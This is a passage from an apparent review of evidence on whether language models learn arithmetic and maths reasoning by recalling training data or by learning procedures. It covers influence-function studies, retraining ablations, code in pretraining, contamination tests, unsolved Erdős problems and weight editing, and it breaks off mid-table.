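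The maths half of the comparison is weak. The Pythia models solved less than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so Wang and colleagues had to measure how closely the models' written solutions resembled the correct ones. Because they define generalization as the lack of a correlation, a model that assigned probabilities at random would count as generalizing. The Command R models could solve most of the questions they were tested on, so there was an ability whose source could be studied.

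The missing correlation for GSM8K is also hard to interpret because the method can miss relevant documents. A document that explains how to find half of a number, using different numbers and words, might contain none of the counted pairs. The model's probabilities would not follow the counts whether it had learned to solve word problems from such documents or had learned nothing.

To check whether the counted documents had an effect, Wang and colleagues estimated influence with the TracIn method, using 50 random documents per question. Documents with both phrases had more influence than documents with only the answer phrase. At the largest model size, influence was highest for TriviaQA. They didn't report this check for GSM8K. A document with both phrases also shares more words with the question, and Matlin and colleagues warn that shared words can drive an influence score.

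In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for a task so that their phrases were either common or rare in the corpus. The 7B OLMo model answered 36.4% of trivia questions correctly with common phrases and 29.8% with rare ones. On GSM8K, it answered 2.5% correctly with common phrases and 3.1% with rare ones. That is a difference of about six answers on a test of about 1,000 problems, which chance could easily produce. Four other models also did slightly better on GSM8K with the rare phrases, but all the results come from only two pairs of instructions.

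### Newer counts on open corpora

Most newer counting studies concern facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often each fact in a multilingual test occurs in OLMo's training data. OLMo was more likely to get frequent facts right at all six training checkpoints examined, and the relationship strengthened as training continued.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) checked the accuracy of co-occurrence counts by counting how often pairs of terms occurred together in the batches that OLMo had trained on up to a given point. By the end of training, a search of whole documents gave very similar counts, about 6% too high. This makes the counts by Wang and colleagues, who also counted within whole documents, more credible, at least for facts.

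A count of pairs may still not be the best predictor. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) compared document counts for OLMo 3 7B with how well a linear formula could reproduce the model's step from a subject, such as a country, to a related object, such as its capital. The correlation was 0.57 for the object's frequency, 0.46 for the frequency of subject and object together, and 0.14 for the subject's frequency. The difference between the first two is small, but if memorized pairs explained the correlation, the pair count should have correlated most strongly.

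For maths, *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) used a model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. The researchers made GSM8K problems and formula calculations less familiar by adding digits to the numbers, turning whole numbers into decimals or writing the problem in base 2. These changes also make the calculation harder, so a drop in accuracy could come from unfamiliarity or difficulty, as with the gap in GPT-J's multiplication.

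### Searching for exact matches

Counting phrases in trillions of tokens requires an index. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace on *infini-gram*, a search engine that stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each one. This puts all occurrences of "7 - 4 = 3" next to each other. Infini-gram finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, and their positions in the list give the count. For 4.6 trillion tokens, each search takes about 42 halvings.

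OLMoTrace keeps one matching passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing those that would be least probable if the tokens were independent. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks the documents by the words they share with the whole conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

For a short sum, OLMoTrace's selection of passages is likely to leave out the most interesting matches. It would keep three passages from a 60-token answer, and a phrase such as "evaluate the expression inside the parentheses" would probably take precedence over "7 - 4 = 3" because its words are rarer. The combinatorics step that OLMoTrace traced for an AIME problem contains a long formula with its numbers filled in, which is both a stored result and an example of a method.

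Small changes to a text can also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested how well OLMoTrace finds the source of code whose variables have been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name interrupts the match and the remaining fragments occur in many documents. Changing the numbers in a worked solution would interrupt a match in the same way.

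Exact matching is more informative when it finds nothing. Finding an equation as common as "7 - 4 = 3" in the training data does not show how a model got the 3. But if a model reliably got 37 * 67 right and its training data did not contain that product in any notation, it could not have recalled the finished result. To rule out recall, the search would have to cover "37 x 67", "67 times 37", typeset formulas and multiplication tables, where the two numbers and their product may be far apart.

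## Evidence from training models with and without procedural data

Searching a corpus can rule out recall of a result that isn't in it, but can't establish what a model learned from the text it does contain. Researchers can test this by changing the training data, training another model and comparing the two. This gives the strongest evidence about where an ability comes from, because it doesn't require approximating the loss curvature or guessing which phrases matter. If two models differ only in whether they saw worked examples, any difference in ability larger than the variation between repeated runs comes from the worked examples.

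Comparing models trained with and without procedural data rarely isolates the effect of that data. Researchers who remove it must either train on fewer tokens or replace it with other data, and either choice changes the training in another way. Removing a worked example also removes the method it demonstrates, the results of particular sums and the layout all at once.

Researchers run such experiments on small models mainly because training large ones takes so much compute. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, pretrained 64 models to study the effect of code. Each run over 200 billion tokens took 4,736 chip-hours for a model with 470 million parameters and 13,824 for one with 2.8 billion. If compute rises in proportion to both parameters and tokens, training a 7B model once on a corpus the size of OLMo 2's would take about 800,000 chip-hours, or 90 years on a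 single chip. An experiment needs a run for each kind of data removed, a control, and several repeats of each. But small models can learn only simple tasks, and a large model might learn the same task differently.

### An order of operations missing from training

*MathaMAGICal* reports the experiment most relevant to the dispute over recall. The researchers trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch. Half of the training text was filtered web text, and the other half was program-generated problems that start with a number and apply operations to it, such as multiplying by 2 and then adding 6. The models were trained on single operations and five two-step orders, but never on adding followed by multiplying. They were then tested on 200 problems in that order, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3 to get 156.

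The generated half came in four families of equal size:

| Family | How it presents multiplying 17 by 2 and adding 6 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | The problem, a marker, then the result of each step (34 and 40) and the final answer, in the layout of the test |
| Verbal procedures | Sentences that give each operation and its result |
| Code traces | Lines of code that update a variable x, with each result in a comment |
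| Primitive facts | The same operations on unrelated numbers, such as 88 * 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418 |

A model trained only on primitive facts would get no examples of one step's result being used in the next. Repeating the same problems made the models worse, so the researchers also kept the average number of repeats equal across the families.

The 152M model solved all 200 test problems a third of the way through its training on 3 billion tokens. The 86M and 152M models trained only on web text solved none, and an 86M model trained only on code also solved none. The successful model can't have recalled complete solutions, because no problem in its training data had the tested order of operations. It only had to generalize modestly, though, because it had practised subtracting and then multiplying, which differs from the test by one operation.

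The model could still have recalled the individual steps. The starting numbers went up to 2,999, the numbers added ranged from 1 to 99, and the multipliers ranged from 2 to 12. That makes 297,000 possible sums and about 34,000 possible products. The training data had about 7 million different problems, so most of these sums and products probably occurred several times.

Outside their training range, none of the models trained on arithmetic got more than 0.5% of sums right when the numbers to add had three digits, or more than 4% of products when the multiplier was 16. Long addition works the same way for three digits as for two, so the models had probably not learned it. But the 152M model multiplied four-digit numbers correctly in 95 of 200 cases, and only 49 of the 200 were in its training range. It therefore got at least 46 products right that it had not practised, which a stored table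 can't explain. It got none right with five-digit numbers.

### What removing each family did

The researchers then took the 152M model at the point where it could solve 17 of the 200 problems and continued training it on 25,600 blocks of text. In each run, they left out 3,200 blocks, the size of one arithmetic family, and trained on the rest eight times. They did three runs with each kind of material removed and three with random blocks removed.

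| Material removed | Problems solved in each run | Average | Compared with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 143, 146, 155 | 148 | |
| Worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | -148 |
| Primitive facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126 | -22 |
| Code traces | 137, 139, 141 | 139 | -9 |
| Verbal procedures | 142, 143, 146 | 143.7 | -4.3 |
| Web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163 | +15 |

The differences for code traces and verbal procedures could easily be due to chance. The gain from removing web text is hard to interpret because the removal also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

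Without worked examples, the models could no longer solve even the 17 problems they had solved before. The models may have needed worked examples to learn how to chain operations, which would strongly support the learned-method account. But worked examples are also the only family laid out like the test, so the models may still have been able to chain operations and only forgotten how to write the answer in the required form. Code traces and verbal procedures also show one result going into the next step, but they did not prevent this loss.

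Another result in *MathaMAGICal* suggests that layout matters a great deal. The researchers posed 783 simple problems, all within the training range, in several forms. Models trained on arithmetic got up to 99% right when the problems used symbols or the wording of the verbal procedures, but at most 2% when they were in ordinary English. If these models have a method, it is tied to the notations they practised. To separate method from layout, the researchers could have tested each model in the layouts of the families left in its training data. If a model trained without worked examples could still add and then multiply in code, it would have lost only the layout.

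The loss of 22 problems from removing primitive facts is easier to interpret, because these facts share neither the test's layout nor its chains of operations. Practice on single operations evidently helped the models with longer problems. This effect would appear whether a model recalls each step or calculates it and improves with practice. In a smaller version of the experiment, the 86M model solved 9.3 fewer problems after removal of primitive facts than after random removal, but the difference was not significant. Removing worked examples again left no problem solved.

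### How the influence scores compare with retraining

The same study checked influence scores from MAGIC, an exact trajectory method, against the results of actually removing training data. The method failed over the full run of the 86M model because the quantity it carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.45% per step, that quantity grows by a factor of about 10^59 over 30,518 steps, which is too large for the usual 32-bit format. Nearly 45% of the scores had no finite value.

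When the researchers limited this growth, the scores were all finite but hardly predicted the results of retraining. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another, not far above chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in the 152M model's training, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99.

They also tried a plain product of gradients at a single checkpoint. Its LDS was between -0.08 and 0.21, yet its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful. So a relevant-looking list of documents does not prove that the underlying scores are accurate. This is a reason for caution about the Command R lists too, although Ruis and colleagues corrected for curvature. The researchers planned to test two methods closer to the one Ruis and colleagues used, but neither produced scores within the computing budget.

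Even accurate rankings of single blocks didn't carry over from one training run to another. When the researchers scored identical blocks but changed the batch size, the optimizer or the damping, the rank correlation between the scores ranged from -0.01 to 0.09. Between runs with different random seeds, it ranged from 0 to 0.08. The two Command R models' scores for the same question had an average correlation of 0.02, but this need not mean that the models had learned from different documents, because influence scores for single documents may disagree this much even between two runs of the same model.

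The pattern across families did carry over. In the 152M model, as the skill appeared, worked examples were 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Primitive facts were 2.1 times as common, code traces 1.4 times and verbal procedures 1.2 times. Each family was over-represented to almost the same degree among the most harmful 5%. The families rank in the same order by the losses when the researchers removed them. With four families, two rankings would match by chance once in 24 times.

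Code was also over-represented at both ends of the Command R rankings, so it was unclear whether it helped. Worked examples were indispensable even though they were over-represented at both ends and had an average score near zero, whereas code traces, which were moderately over-represented at both ends, had no detectable benefit. Only retraining could tell these two cases apart.

### Code as preparation for maths

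In a further experiment, *MathaMAGICal* trained one 86M model on 300 million tokens of web text and another on 300 million tokens of code. Neither had trained on the arithmetic families at that point. Both then went through the same 800 steps of maths training. The model that started with code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the model that started with web text solved 26.

The gap shrank with more training. The researchers went back to a checkpoint in each model's maths phase just before its accuracy rose, and trained for 600 more steps with random blocks removed. The models that had started with code then solved an average of 160.5 problems, and the others 129.5. Code seems to have given the models a head start on an ability that they can also develop after starting with web text. Part of the head start may again come from layout, because the labels, colons and vertical bars in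 the test problems make them look more like code than prose. Removing the code traces from the maths phase itself did no more harm than removing random blocks.

Larger experiments have varied the share of code in pretraining. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained models with 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens each. At the smaller size, a model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained only on text. This gain is relative, so a score of 50 would rise to 54.4. A model that started on an even mix of code and text and continued on mostly text gained 8.2%. On tests of world knowledge, it scored 4.1% higher than the text-only model and 21% higher than the model that started on code alone, which implies that starting on code alone lowered the knowledge score by about 14% relative to the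 text-only model.

The reasoning score in Aryabumi and colleagues' study averages 11 tests in ordinary language, such as completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to, so it provides little evidence about arithmetic. The team could not afford very large runs, but VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks* quotes them as saying they expect the findings to hold for larger models.

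In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models with 374 million parameters on mixtures of text and code, using five random seeds for each mixture, and tested them on arithmetic and other tasks. In one design, code replaced up to 90% of the text while the total stayed at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code.

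When code replaced other training data and the total stayed fixed, accuracy on arithmetic rose until code made up 40% to 50% of the data, then tended to fall. When code was added without removing other data, accuracy rose modestly. In both designs, the effect was larger for longer numbers. However, the questions were multiple-choice, so the gain may come from better estimates rather than better multiplication. For example, the seven options for 68824 times 42716 include "banana", "house" and two numbers with the wrong number of digits, so a model that can judge the size of the product has only three left to choose from. Code also lowered scores on general knowledge and on some tasks that depend on grammar or word structure.

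#### Programs or explanations

In a newer and much larger experiment, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026) found that code can make a model worse at maths. They built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They trained one set of models on everything and another without the standalone programs, keeping the total number of tokens the same.

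The models trained on the programs were better at programming but scored 14.38% lower overall on maths benchmarks. The drops were large on hard problems, including MATH and OlympiadBench, and small on the school problems of GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gains earlier studies credited to code came from mixtures of code, language and mathematics.

Their comparison measures the value of programs relative to the text that replaces them. When they removed the programs, they filled the gap with more of everything else, including maths. If programs made up a fifth of a corpus, for example, removing them this way would give the model 25% more maths text. The result therefore does not show that programs harm mathematical ability when the amount of maths text stays the same. Petty and colleagues' second design is better suited to that question because it adds code without removing text,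 and in that design code did not harm arithmetic. But their models were far smaller, and their code included comments. They suspected that pairing a program with a description of what it does may matter.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their explanation by increasing the share of the maths text made up of highly structured samples that support reasoning in several steps. Scores on hard maths problems rose substantially, while scores on programming fell by about 1%. This is better evidence for the value of procedural documents than the results of removing programs, because the number of maths tokens did not change. It also fits the Command R rankings, in which StackExchange, where people explain code and formulas to one another, was the most over-represented source for maths questions.

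*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports a similar result from 8B models, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different maths collection. The model trained on the best part of the paper's new collection of maths web pages scored 40.6 on MATH, 4.8 points more than the model trained on the best part of FineMath, an older collection. Its lead on GSM8K was only 0.3 points. It also did better at programming, which the developers attribute to code snippets that their processing had left intact in the maths pages. Since the collections differ in many other ways, this is only indirect evidence about the effect of mixing code and explanation.

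### Text generated by simple algorithms

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses "procedural" differently from Ruis and colleagues, for whom a procedural document explains or carries out a method, such as finding a slope. In *Procedural Pretraining*, procedural data is any output of a simple algorithm, such as a random list followed by the same list in order, or a string of correctly matched brackets. These strings don't explain the rules behind them or refer to the world.

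Jiang and colleagues trained models on short sequences of this kind before any ordinary training. They started with two-layer models, which then trained on an algorithmic task. The table gives accuracy in percent after two such warm-ups, one on removing duplicates from a list and the other on predicting the next state of a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones that changes by a fixed rule.

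| Warm-up | Finding a value in a long list | Adding 5-digit numbers | Adding 10-digit numbers written backwards | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates, whole model kept | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Removing duplicates, only attention layers kept | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Cellular automaton, whole model kept | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |

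Some warm-up tasks helped a great deal, but others did harm. Warming up on removing duplicates, for example, lowered accuracy on numbers written backwards from 76.4% to 44.6%. The benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within the warm-up sequences, so it came from the structure of the sequences rather than from the symbols themselves.

The researchers then moved to ordinary pretraining text. After a warm-up of 2.1 million tokens, a model needed only 55% as much web text as the standard model to reach the same loss, and 67% as much documented code. For maths it needed 86% as much data, after a warm-up of 10.4 million tokens. A longer warm-up did not always help more. These gains are in predicting text, and the later tests covered language, programming and common sense, so it is unknown whether the warm-up helps a larger model solve maths problems. Jiang and colleagues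 tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and name the small scale as a limitation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, tests a related warm-up before four corpora, from plain web text to a mixture with 12% code.

The warm-up sequences contain no sums, so a model that adds better after sorting lists or following a cellular automaton can't be recalling sums from them. It has learned something more general that makes addition easier to learn afterwards. This shows that such learning is possible, but not that models learn arithmetic from the web this way. Most of the gain for undocumented code came from the attention layers, while both attention and feed-forward layers mattered for maths. This adds to the doubts about the Command R scores, which left out the attention layers.

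### Reasoning data before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers used to keep step-by-step solutions for the stages after pretraining. The influence study by Kou and colleagues traced gains from such solutions in fine-tuning, but a pretrained model may already have the ability that the solutions bring out. Researchers can test what introducing this kind of data earlier adds by pretraining one model with it and another without it.

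In a large-scale study, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter and others pretrained four models, one without reasoning data and three with different sets of it. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning data of varying quality and diversity, and applied reinforcement learning to see whether an early advantage lasts. According to *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the study found that reasoning examples in pretraining brought benefits that the same kind of training after pretraining could not fully provide. The 2026 paper also cites a 2025 study by Wang and others, in which maths text and long reasoning traces late in pretraining improved both the base model and its results after reinforcement learning.

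If fine-tuning could supply the whole ability, the timing would not matter, so the result supports the view that much of a model's reasoning ability forms in pretraining. It does not show whether the model recalls answers or has learned a method, because reasoning traces supply both procedures and answers, and web-scale maths data may overlap with the benchmarks. Developers have begun to mix such material into the early stages of training. According to Huang and colleagues, the recipe for OLMo 3 adds thinking traces in a middle stage, and the recipe for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano adds fine-tuning examples in pretraining. The Command R results may not carry over to these models, because their pretraining data contain far more text formatted like a model's own answers than a plain web corpus does.

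#### Facts and chains of facts

Huang and colleagues asked how much of a fixed training budget should go to reasoning traces and how much to single facts. They built an artificial world with 64 places and 8 kinds of move. Each move from each place leads to a fixed destination, which gives 512 facts. One type of training example gave a starting place and a series of moves but taught only the first destination, which is one fact. The other type was a reasoning trace that taught every destination along the way.

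A one-layer model saw all 512 facts in isolation, but some of them never appeared in a reasoning trace. It was tested on chains that included at least one of these withheld facts, so it had to use a fact it knew in a role where it had never seen it. Training on a mixture of isolated facts and reasoning traces worked better than training on either alone. This is a small-scale example of combining recall with method, since the isolated facts supply the steps and the traces teach the model to link them.

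The best share of single facts generally rose as the chains got longer. Huang and colleagues explain that longer traces use more of the budget, so the model is trained on fewer facts unless the mixture is adjusted to compensate. The best share also rose as the traces covered more of the facts, with exceptions among the shorter chains. They derived the same two trends mathematically for a simplified model. In experiments on maths pretraining data, they again found that the best mixture depends on how complex the reasoning is and how much the data cover.

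### Whether to collect procedures or cover every case

Ruis and colleagues conclude from the Command R study that, to teach a model to reason, developers could concentrate on documents that demonstrate procedures for many kinds of problem and may not need data on every possible case.

The training experiments support half of this advice. The 152M model learned to add and then multiply without any examples in that order, so developers need not cover every combination of steps. But they do need to cover the individual steps. The same model solved 22 fewer problems when primitive facts were removed, and its accuracy fell to almost zero just outside the range of numbers it had trained on. Huang and colleagues' model relied more on single facts as the chains got longer. Covering the steps takes fewer examples than covering the combinations. The two-step questions in the Command R study involve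 610 subtractions and multiplications but 4,200 questions, and the gap widens with every further step.

Procedural data in one layout is also not enough. The models that solved 99% of problems in symbols and 2% in English had trained on plenty of procedures, but only in a few fixed notations. A web corpus has far more variety, which may be partly why larger models can handle questions worded in many ways. None of these experiments varied the layout while keeping the method the same.

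#### Past influence and future usefulness

The advice also assumes that the kind of data that helped a model in the past is the kind to give it next. Matlin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *MathaMAGICal*, dispute this. They argue that data that built an ability may add little once the model has it, and data that did nothing earlier may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. They define the value of a change to the data relative to the model's current state, the rest of the mixture and the remaining training budget.

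Influence scores in *MathaMAGICal* changed in this way. Worked examples were most over-represented among the influential blocks before the model could solve any test problem, while primitive facts were most over-represented as its accuracy was rising. After the model had mastered the skill, the effect of removing 1% of the blocks varied 44 times less between removals than before it had begun to learn the skill. This supports the concern that scores from a finished model, such as those in the Command R study, can miss the documents that first helped it learn a skill.

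Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the effect of training data depends on the model being trained. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) had two stronger models answer 12,000 maths problems. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on either the answer it considered most probable for each problem or the one it considered least probable. The table shows how many points higher the smaller model scored with probable answers, averaged over ten test sets. Negative numbers mean that improbable answers worked better.

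| Model size | After one pass through the data | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 3B | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| 4B | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| 7B | 7.6 | -1.0 |
| 8B | 4.0 | -1.5 |

Training on familiar answers helped every model more at first, and the small models throughout. The two largest models eventually gained slightly more from unfamiliar answers. This reversal is less convincing than the shrinking advantage of familiar answers. It is small, and Dang and colleagues report the best of 20 checkpoints for each test, which favours whichever kind of training has noisier scores. The models also differ in more than size, since the 7B model specializes in maths and the 4B and 8B models belong to a newer generation.

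Choosing data by how easily a model learns them also has problems. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied only 30% of the pretraining data and found that practice had a detectable effect on 14 of 27 tasks. But the kinds of task that were easiest to teach were not the ones that helped most with programming later. An automatic scheduler that adjusted the mixture according to the model's loss cut the source most relevant to the goal to below 5% within 5,000 steps, and it finished behind all three fixed control mixtures.

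Matlin and colleagues still think attribution can help developers choose data, as long as they look for properties that make documents useful instead of reusing a ranking from an earlier run. They separate five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These data contributed to an ability | Influence estimates for a stated target and a stated change to the data | Whether the data would help in later training |
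| A certain property explains the contribution | Reading the data and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model depended on that property |
| The relationship holds for new cases | Predictions checked against evidence that played no part in making them | Whether changing the data has the predicted effect |
| A change to the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change and looks for side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
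| The data shaped the model's computation in a certain way | A separately tested account that links data, internal workings and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

The Command R study offers evidence that procedural documents contributed to the model's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the model learned from the methods in these documents, but their layout could also explain the result. *MathaMAGICal* tested a change to the training data, but only in small models and with one test layout. The advice to collect procedural documents is a claim about what would help in the next training run, and the most relevant evidence for it so far is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues with structured maths text.

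Matlin and colleagues propose an experiment that could prove them wrong, though they report no experiments themselves. Developers would use attribution to find a property of useful documents, select new data by that property, and compare the resulting model with models trained on data selected by methods that need less compute, such as a quality classifier. Every method would get the same total compute, including the compute used to find the property. If selection based on attribution did not produce the best model on a new corpus, developers would have no reason to use it.

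## Evidence from altered problems, new problems and edited weights

The studies described so far started from the training data. Researchers can also test the finished model by changing a problem until a memorized answer no longer fits, posing a problem that nobody has solved, or deleting some of the model's weights to see which abilities disappear. These tests can't identify the documents behind an ability, but they show more directly what kind of ability it is.

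### Changed rules and longer chains

46 + 35 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where 6 + 5 makes one nine and two ones. Someone who understands column addition only has to carry at nine instead of ten. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), researchers gave language models familiar tasks, both in their usual form and with a changed rule, such as a different number base. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), they used 11 tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2.

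The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, with or without step-by-step reasoning, but still better than chance in most cases. In a separate check of whether the models understood the new rule, GPT-4 usually passed, so misunderstanding explains little of its drop in performance. A model that only recalled answers should do no better than chance under a new rule, and a model with a fully general method should do almost as well as before. The models instead seem to have learned procedures that work best under the usual conditions, much as GPT-4 could decode common shift ciphers but not rare ones.

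*Faith and Fate* (2023) covers tasks with many dependent steps, including long multiplication and logic puzzles. It examines surface patterns that give part of an answer without the full calculation. For example, a model can get the last digit of 37 * 67 right from 7 * 7 = 49 alone. The paper also examines how errors build up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 10 steps correctly 82% of the time and 50 steps 36% of the time. A model can therefore have learned the right procedure and still fail most long problems.

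### Changed numbers and fresh questions

A milder test keeps the rules and changes only the numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did this with school word problems from GSM8K, and models' accuracy varied noticeably between versions of the same problem. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates logical errors from arithmetic errors. The table shows the increase in models' logical error rate, in percentage points, from the original questions to those with the mildest change of numbers.

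| Model | Rise in logical errors |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about 1 |
| GPT-4o | about 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | -2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | -2 |

A model that had memorized the solutions should make more logical errors once the numbers no longer match, as Gemma and Mistral did. Two models made fewer, which suggests that differences of one or two points are noise. But arithmetic errors became steadily more common as the numbers grew, which we would expect from a model that chooses the right steps but calculates unreliably.

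Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a new set of problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K questions tended to lose more accuracy (squared Spearman correlation 0.36, or a correlation of 0.6). Slightly harder questions would lower every model's accuracy but would not produce this correlation, so some models had probably memorized part of GSM8K. But because accuracy fell by at most 8%, most of what these models could do carried over to questions they had never seen.

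Contamination can have a much larger effect than this. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and others fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded test questions, and its scores on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, rose to about the level of GPT-4. A search for matching runs of words would probably have missed the reworded questions. The experiment shows how much training directly on the test can raise scores, whereas GSM1k gives an idea of how much ordinary leaks had inflated them by 2024.

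All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gaps can't be used to estimate the gaps in current models. McCoy and colleagues had found a gap between common and rare tasks, but it largely disappeared with o1-preview. Like o1-preview, leading models now write out long reasoning traces.

### Problems without a published answer

Developers can't leak the answer to an unsolved problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom assembled 68 conjectures for Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. The conjectures, all open in August 2026, come from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of more than 1,200 such problems, chose the ones he considered hardest and most interesting.

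Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with 72 hours and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI, solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of the two, problem 126, concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set. The pairs in {1, 2, 3} add up to 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Turán proved in 1934 that for a set of n numbers, the count of such primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Erdős later asked whether it always grows faster than that. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n. When n is a million, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

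Adamczewski and Bloom also ran further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, at a cost of more than $220,000. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems. Where it solved a problem several times, they made a first, rough comparison of the arguments:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | 3 |
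| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | |

#### What an unsolved problem rules out

The model can't be reciting a solution that nobody has published. The different arguments for problems 74 and 126 are also evidence against recall, because a stored proof should come out much the same each time.

This depends on the problem really being unsolved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that were already in the literature, and Bloom's website listed the problems as open because he didn't know of them. Lean would not have exposed this mistake, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. The mistake is less likely with the 68 conjectures because mathematicians have given most of them a lot of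 attention and would probably have noticed a published solution.

The protection also weakens with time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had training data from after June 2026, so none could have learned these solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can exclude problems solved before the model's training data ended.

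#### What it leaves open

A new proof can consist of known techniques in a new arrangement. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famously difficult problem. But Quanta Magazine reports that another AI solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Both kinds of solution require the model to choose techniques and adapt them to a new question. This fits with procedural knowledge, though Kambhampati could still describe the choice of technique as approximate retrieval.

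The results are also weak evidence about pretraining. The models could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, use algebra software and check partial proofs in Lean. They had also gone through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Outside researchers can't trace the proofs to training documents, because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

The failures are not evidence of recall either, because a model may find an argument but run out of budget before it can write the argument in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI proof about distances between points in the plane that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Much of that code derived a known result that Lean's library lacked.

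### Removing the weights that recite

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited the 7B version of OLMo 2 so that it could no longer recite training text, and measured what else it lost. They used K-FAC, the approximation of the loss curvature on which EK-FAC is based.

K-FAC divides a weight matrix into components, each of which responds to one pattern in the layer's input and produces one pattern in its output. A component that the model uses for many texts has high average curvature, while one that helps recite only a single passage has low average curvature, even if that passage depends on it heavily. Merullo and colleagues therefore ranked the components in three of the later layers by average curvature, kept the highest-ranked ones until they accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

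The edit cut the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on other tasks.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
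|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
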